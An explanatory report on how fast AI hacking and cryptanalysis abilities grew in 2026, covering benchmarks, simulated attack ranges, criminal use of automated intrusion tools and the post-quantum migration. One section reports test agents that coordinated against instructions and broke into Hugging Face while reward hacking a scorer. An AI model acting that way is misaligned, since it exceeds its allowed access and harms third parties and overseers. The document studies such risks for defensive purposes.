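A computer can usually check whether an attack on software worked. In capture-the-flag exercises, the organiser hides a secret string in a system, and a model that returns the string has normally broken in. Returning the string can therefore earn a verifiable reward, much like matching the known answer to a mathematics problem.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. This is good evidence for the second premise, although OpenAI built and ran the test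 itself.

Other parts of an attack are harder to check automatically, such as avoiding notice, judging which files are worth stealing and deciding when to stop. A developer could build a simulated security team for a model to practise against, but success there would show only that the model can fool the simulation.

### How fast the measured ability is growing

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the UK government's AISI applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. At the 80% success rate AISI uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

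In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend or a one-time jump.

The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives values between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger weakness. AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't show where it would start to fail.

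AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The limit keeps results comparable over the years but understates what the newest models can do. Without it, these models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a second estimate with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The two groups agree that growth has sped up, and their recent figures are a month apart. But both use METR's method, which is biased towards tidy tasks that a computer can score.

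### Simulated networks

A single task tests one skill, while a real attack needs many steps across several machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first full completion, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce an improvement at least that large about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. Together,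 the two results make a real improvement likely.

These ranges are much easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. They contain planted weaknesses that form a route to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody monitors the ranges, they have no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

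AISI then spent five months building a harder range with better security and no planted route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With only 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 78%, which would still be high enough for any attacker.

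GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If those figures held outside the laboratory, attacks on this kind of network would be neither slow nor scarce.

They might not hold for several reasons. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards.

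Other limits of the test may make it understate what the models can do. AISI thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could improve the results. It calls them "a floor, not a ceiling" in a passage quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is right for attacks on this range, but the range has no defenders, so the results don't set a lower or upper limit on how well the models would do against a defended company.

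### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the company's rules, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

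OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Millions of people use these products, so the tests are more relevant to the third premise than tests on a simulated network. But OpenAI describes only two products, while the first condition refers to many systems.

OpenAI assessed its own model, and a Critical label advertises how capable a product is. But the label also required the company to delay parts of the development and restrict access, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate. AISI's later result gives some independent support for the second condition, because its researchers gave GPT-6 Astra an objective but no guidance on how to reach it.

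### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human directing them to. The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for METR, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. It found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway, which makes the attack an extreme case of reward hacking.

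The incident shows that ability in tests can carry over to a live system whose owner had no part in the exercise, but it is weaker evidence of how often that would happen. This was one success by hundreds of agents over several days, and some of them ran on an unusually persistent internal model that outsiders couldn't use. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues also had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

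In November the FBI warned about criminal use of ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out many stages of an intrusion. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that the tool greatly shortens the time it takes to combine attack techniques. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other targets. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, and the FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can run several such operations at once.

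Most of these attackers used cheap Chinese models, mainly from DeepSeek's Flash family, rather than anything like GPT-6 Astra. The assumption can therefore fail without frontier abilities, because enough targets have ordinary weaknesses. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The figure comes from the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In the same review, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their goals.

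The number of attacks seems to be rising too. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of that increase may be because victims became more alert to signs of AI after the FBI's warning.

The third premise is well supported for organisations with weak defences but largely untested for those with strong ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who says that AISI's latest results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI plans to build ranges with active defenders, which would provide the missing evidence.

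### Tests before release as an upper limit

Developers and governments test models before release partly to learn the worst the models could do. A test can only establish that limit for the budget, software and model version the testers used.

A test's token limit matters because users can later let the model use more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder range used 73 million tokens. The 2.5 million limit in AISI's time-horizon series would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, and the test would probably have recorded a failure.

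Repeated attempts also raise the limit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. On a real network, though, each failed attempt would give the defenders another chance to notice the attack, which the range doesn't take into account.

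A model can also change after the test. AISI's second round with Mythos Preview used a newer version under the same name, and the institute warns that notable jumps can happen without a new release. Developers, including OpenAI in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, also report that a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring.

Tests before release are still useful for finding abilities a model clearly has, but they are poor evidence that an ability is absent, especially when the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. To find a model's real limit, testers would have to keep increasing the budget until the score levels off, then repeat the test whenever the model or its software changes.

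### Training compute as a legal threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, on the assumption that compute roughly tracks capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Reasoning training weakens the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning training raised some test scores as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would have, while probably adding less than 20% to training compute. A developer that used 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and added 20% for reasoning training would use 0.96 × 10²⁵ in total, just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. On the tests that benefit most, the model could perform like one pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵, eight times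 the threshold.

Distillation weakens the link further, because a small model can learn from a large model's answers. The thresholds also don't cover the compute that users devote to answers after release. The same model can fail with a little of this compute and succeed with a lot, though its training compute is the same.

The problem should shrink in one respect as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. California's law counts that compute as part of training, so a developer that uses as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining reaches the law's threshold with half as much pretraining. The European rule also lets regulators designate a model below its compute threshold on other grounds.

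Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, so a compute threshold works reasonably well for choosing which models to examine first. A model below the threshold may still be dangerous, and that danger could go undetected if the law exempts the model from testing.

### A defender who needs six months

The most capable models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer, which can monitor users and cut off their access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, remove the safeguards and keep a copy permanently. Defenders can use the time between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open-weight one to prepare.

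AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models now trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on single hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it is based on few ranges.

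Suppose that an organisation needs six months to replace old equipment and tighten its security. The next table shows its position when open-weight models catch up, depending on when it starts:

| Lag | Starts when the closed model appears | Starts three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 5 months |
| 7 months | 1 month to spare | Exposed for 2 months |
| 10 months | 4 months to spare | 1 month to spare |

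An organisation that started its six months of work at once would have finished in time with the 2025 lag, but may not with the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months. If it delays by three months, it will finish too late even at the longest current lag. For example, GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and if that lag holds, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027. An organisation that began work in September will finish in March, while one that waited for AISI's announcement of 1 December will finish in June.

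That projection assumes that open-weight models can repeat the large jumps of 2026, and AISI says its results can't predict whether they will. The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. Moonshot released it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 has also completed that range, which suggests that open-weight models lag by little more than three months. But it averaged only 17 steps, well below Mythos Preview's 22 and close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was released five months before Kimi K3.

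The gap was wider on harder work. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The best American models fully exploited an average of 20 out of 41 software flaws, while Kimi K3 fully exploited none. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, likewise found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the best closed models keep a clear advantage on the hardest tasks, though the gap may be shrinking on some long ones.

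Open-weight models can also be much cheaper than the closed models they match. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. By the time open-weight models gain an ability, many more people may be able to afford to use it.

Some attackers steal access to AI models rather than wait for open-weight ones. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found that one group used ARTEX to steal the keys that give customers access to AI models, then used those keys to pay for more theft. Developers can cancel stolen keys, but only after they notice the theft.

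### What defenders can do with the same models

Defenders have advantages in using AI. A software company has its own source code, can search it for flaws before release and doesn't have to hide. Once it fixes a flaw and customers install the update, attackers can no longer use that flaw. OpenAI's restricted security model found 81 serious flaws in Firefox this way, and AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

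Restricted access can give defenders a head start. OpenAI offered Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects the safeguards to slow or block some of defenders' legitimate security work too.

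Organisations can also patch faster. Haigh advises them to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, take unnecessary systems off the internet and shut down old equipment that they can't update. He admits that none of this advice is new. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a 90-day FBI campaign to help organisations resist AI-driven intrusions, which would fit within even a four-month lag. An organisation that needs six months for a full overhaul can make its most exposed systems safer much sooner.

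The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, concluded in its February 2026 edition that it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. That edition came out before Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face incident and AISI's hardest range, all of which raised estimates of what an attacker can do. They don't settle which side gains more, because no comparable tests measure how much faster defenders now find flaws, install fixes and detect intruders.

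The answer will probably differ between organisations. A large software company can run the newest models on its own code every night and send out fixes automatically. A hospital may depend on machines whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates, and finding flaws in them faster doesn't help if nobody can fix them.

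## Testing the assumption that cryptographic problems stay hard

Encryption is safe only while certain mathematical problems take too much computation to solve. When a browser connects to a bank, the two agree on a secret key in a fraction of a second. To find that key, an eavesdropper has to solve a problem that, as far as cryptographers know, would keep every computer on earth busy for longer than the universe has existed. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers believe there is none because skilled people have searched for decades without finding one. They call this belief a hardness assumption.

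The number of people who have looked is fairly small. A cryptographer argues in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that too few have studied these problems, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Fast progress in AI mathematics matters here because it adds effort. Suppose that specialists have spent $N$ working years on a problem without success. If we know nothing else about it, a crude estimate of the chance that it falls during the next $M$ years of work is

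$$P=\frac{M}{N+M}$$

A problem that has survived 1,000 working years of effort, with 50 more added each calendar year, has about a 5% chance of being broken in the next year. If AI raises the yearly effort to 500 working years, the chance is 33%. The formula treats AI work as equal to an expert's, and a problem with no shortcut will survive any amount of work. But it shows how an assumption can become less safe before anyone finds an attack. Surviving a year of greater effort is also stronger evidence that the problem is hard, so if it does survive, its risk for the following year drops to 25%.

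Four terms come up throughout the events of 2026:

- RSA relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product.
- Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of working out how many times someone added a point on a curve to itself.
- Lattice schemes rely on the difficulty of finding short distances in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions.
- Post-quantum cryptography, as the IETF (a body that sets internet standards) defines it, aims to resist both ordinary and quantum computers.

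A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, though nobody has built one. To prepare, in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published two standards based on lattice problems. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA to sign messages and software so that others can check where they came from. Both need more data than the methods they replace. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for a key agreement with a common version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic curve.

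### A better growth rate and a practical attack

An algorithm's growth rate, or asymptotic cost, describes how fast its cost rises as keys get longer. A practical attack has to be cheap at the key lengths people use. Take an invented cipher whose best known attack needs $2^{n/2}$ steps for a key of $n$ bits. Someone then finds a method that needs $2^{300+n/4}$:

| Key length | Old attack | New attack |
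|---|---|---|
| 256 bits (in use) | $2^{128}$ steps | $2^{364}$ steps |
| 1,200 bits | $2^{600}$ | $2^{600}$ |
| 2,400 bits | $2^{1200}$ | $2^{900}$ |

The new method is a real advance because its exponent grows half as fast as the old one's. However, it beats the old attack only for keys longer than 1,200 bits, which nobody uses and which neither attack could feasibly break. Later work could reduce the constant in the exponent. If it fell from 300 to 50, the attack on a 256-bit key would take $2^{114}$ steps, about 16,000 times fewer than the old one. That is still far out of reach, but the cipher would have a smaller safety margin.

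The same caution applies to the most famous open question in computing, whether P equals NP. If it does, every problem whose answers a computer can check efficiently can also be solved efficiently. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that even then, the effect on encryption would depend on how fast the solutions were in practice.

### HAWK and a weakened AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found on encryption algorithms themselves, rather than on programmers' mistakes in using them. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme in the third round of a NIST competition. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden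 symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether anyone could find it until Mythos did.

The number of steps the attack needs still grows exponentially, but the exponent is roughly half what it was. For a small version called HAWK-256, the expected number of steps fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. If $2^{38}$ steps took three hours, $2^{64}$ would take about 23,000 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove most of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it from the competition, according to Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing digital certificates.

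HAWK is the best public example of an assumption that failed under closer scrutiny. Mythos applied known tools more thoroughly, without new mathematics, and its supervisor was not a lattice expert. But human researchers often break young schemes too. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, could be completely broken in an hour on a laptop. HAWK's failure is therefore stronger evidence about lightly studied schemes than about RSA, which people have been attacking since the 1970s.

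The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key. The version Mythos studied normally scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers attack it with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos sped up the best attack of its type on 7 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker must still get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

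A later result on LEA, a cipher for small devices, looks stronger. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. Mythos's attack needed fewer than $2^{30}$ messages, about a billion, and less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was still studying the result when it announced it.

If an attack can be run, anyone can check it by seeing whether it recovers the key. Mythos found the AES attack in a week, but the attack takes too much computation to run, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. *some notes about anthropics new results* describes this checking as the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing convincing false results than real ones. Checking also limits how fast AI can produce trusted attacks, at least when the attacks can't be tested by running them.

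### How much reasoning training had to do with it

Anthropic published its prompts, its costs and Claude's chain of thought for the main idea in the AES attack, but did not say how it had trained the model for such work. Reasoning training is a plausible cause of the model's success. A recovered secret key is as easy to check as the answer to a mathematics problem, so key recovery could serve as a verifiable reward. The AES work also took a billion output tokens, and reasoning training makes long thinking more productive. But Mythos is larger than earlier Claude models, and better pretraining could have contributed too. Anthropic disclosed even less about the unreleased models behind its November results.

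Outsiders could use open models to measure how much reasoning training helps with cryptanalysis. They could run a base model and its reasoning-trained version, each with the same number of tokens, on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic and three universities built for testing language models. This comparison wouldn't show what produced the Mythos results.

### The lattice papers of November

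On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes calculations faster but might also help an attacker. According to the official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, the best known attacks did not use the pattern. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted that passage in June during a dispute over the standard's safety.

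Like the new attack on the invented cipher, Anthropic's algorithm scales better than earlier methods but is much slower at real key sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 researchers, estimated that breaking today's standards with it would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). A trillionfold improvement would still leave a 290-digit number. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), independent reviewers said the attack needs a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

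The result means that if engineers scaled the standards up to larger keys in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The review group expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they could ever make the actual standards easier to attack. The papers give no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

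In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, but describes the result as "a limited signal" that structured lattices might have weaknesses. The other three papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

Lattice cryptography had already had two false alarms, neither from an AI company. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2024) describes a claimed quantum attack in which reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw. In July 2026 the quantum-computing researcher Daniel Simon circulated a draft that, if correct, would have badly damaged confidence in lattice cryptography. About two weeks later, Keyfactor reports, three other researchers proved that his argument couldn't lead to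 an efficient algorithm. Anthropic's claim is much more modest than either, and its papers come with proofs in Lean, according to Gigazine's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* (2026). Lean can confirm a theorem about growth rates, but people still have to work out what the theorem means for a real system.

### The official statements of December

The next warning came on 2 December, in a joint statement by the US National Cyber Director's office, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. They didn't name the algorithms affected or describe the discoveries.

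NSA's separate notice that day sounded more alarming, describing the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat". Steve Povolny, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, sees no contradiction, because the joint statement assesses what attackers can do now, while NSA also worries about adversaries who record encrypted messages today to read them later.

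The NSA advised owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, list every place they use older algorithms, and buy equipment that can switch algorithms later. Signatures on firmware, the software built into devices, should be switched early because they may be impossible to change after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

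The guidance also told operators to remove several methods that many websites and cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that NSA didn't call any of these methods broken and doesn't currently approve any of them for the systems the guidance covers. NSA kept the lattice standards and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where operators can't upgrade yet.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies endorsed the government's push in a joint statement. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes them promising to help organisations and governments make the change across the internet. On 3 December, NIST then said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after reviewing Anthropic's research and promised to retire older standards sooner, but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster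 phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

### What people have inferred

Everything more specific about the discoveries is second-hand or guesswork. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that he advised people to assume it affects both RSA and elliptic curves. But Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* notes that he didn't disclose what he had learned or which systems are actually at risk. Cloudflare had called Anthropic's published papers "purely theoretical" the day before, so Prince was presumably talking about something else.

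Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, tried to infer the discovery from NSA's choice of algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, while RSA and the larger curve P-384 might be safe for now. But NSA's ban on 256-bit curves in these systems wasn't new, which weakens his inference. Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of those curves, was broken. He added that cryptographers call a system broken if an attack needs less computing power than the designers intended, even if nobody has enough to run it.

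In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says it understands that there has been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers, though nobody has told it the details. Its engineers assume that a well-funded state might now be able to attack such a system. Firefox will prefer P-384 to the 256-bit curves where post-quantum protection isn't available.

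These accounts broadly agree, but they may all come from the same few briefings. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi says that OpenAI and Anthropic both made unpublished discoveries. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian's understanding is that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

There may also be a public clue. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* briefly describes an October preprint by researchers in Bochum, which no reviewers have yet approved. It claims an algorithm for elliptic curves of $b$ bits that takes

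$$2^{O\left(b/(\log b)^{1/4}\right)}$$

steps on an ordinary computer. The letter $O$ hides a constant, and the report gives no cost for P-256. The best general method needs about $2^{128}$ steps. With logarithms to base 2, a hidden constant of 1/2 would reduce that to about $2^{76}$, which a rich state might conceivably manage, while P-384 would still take about $2^{112}$. With a constant of 1, the new method would need $2^{152}$ steps on P-256 and be useless there. The formula alone can't tell a defender which case is true.

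### Evidence that would decide the matter

| Evidence | Effect on the case | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that others can repeat at key sizes in use | Confirms it | None is public |
| A standard withdrawn because of an AI finding | Confirms it | HAWK has gone, but it was only a candidate |
| A lower official estimate of a system's security | Confirms it | NIST is reassessing the older standards and has published no new figures |
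| Independent review that finds no practical effect | Weakens it | This is the result for the lattice papers, but the other discoveries have had no public review |
| Long AI effort without progress | Weakens it | Anthropic couldn't extend its lattice attack to systems in use, but its announcement didn't quantify the effort |

An earlier retirement date for P-256 would not be enough to confirm the case, since NIST had already planned to phase out the curve after 2030 because of quantum computers. Official security estimates would be more informative if they separated attacks by ordinary computers from attacks by quantum computers.

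Evidence of failed attempts will be scarce unless AI companies publish it. Experts quoted by The Free Press Journal want them to report what they tried, which problems they couldn't solve and how much effort they spent. Those figures would supply the $M$ in the formula for how likely a problem is to be solved. Without them, outsiders hear about the successes but can't tell whether a year with no reported break means that RSA withstood an enormous effort or that nobody tried very hard.

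### Migrating before the details are public

Waiting for proof that encryption can be broken is risky when data must stay secret for a long time. Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years, it switches to post-quantum encryption in 2030, and an attacker has been recording its traffic. If the old encryption is broken in 2040, the attacker can read records sent between 2020 and 2030 while they still need to be private. If it is broken in 2035, the exposed period starts in 2015. Switching in 2028 instead would protect everything sent after that, but not what the attacker had already copied.

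The US and UK deadlines, both set before the December warning, allow more time than that example might suggest is wise. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says US agencies must move their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures, with most of the rest due by 2035. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*, the UK's NCSC kept its dates after the lattice papers. It asks organisations to finish planning by 2028, move high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the work by 2035.

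The review group, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, argues that firms should continue moving to post-quantum cryptography despite the lattice papers, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The group also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to defeat both. Firefox already prefers a hybrid of ML-KEM and a 256-bit elliptic curve. If the rumours about those curves are right, the hybrid's security depends mainly on ML-KEM, whose long-term safety Anthropic now trusts a little less. The hybrid would still be at least as hard to break as the stronger of its two parts.

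Browsers have made the most progress towards post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare reported that post-quantum encryption protected 73% of the human web traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Signatures are further behind, and no publicly trusted authority yet issues post-quantum certificates for websites, according to Mozilla. Soghoian warns that a hurried replacement could cost more than a planned one and take important systems offline. Whichever algorithm turns out to be weak, an organisation can reduce that risk by first listing where it uses each one and making them easy to replace.
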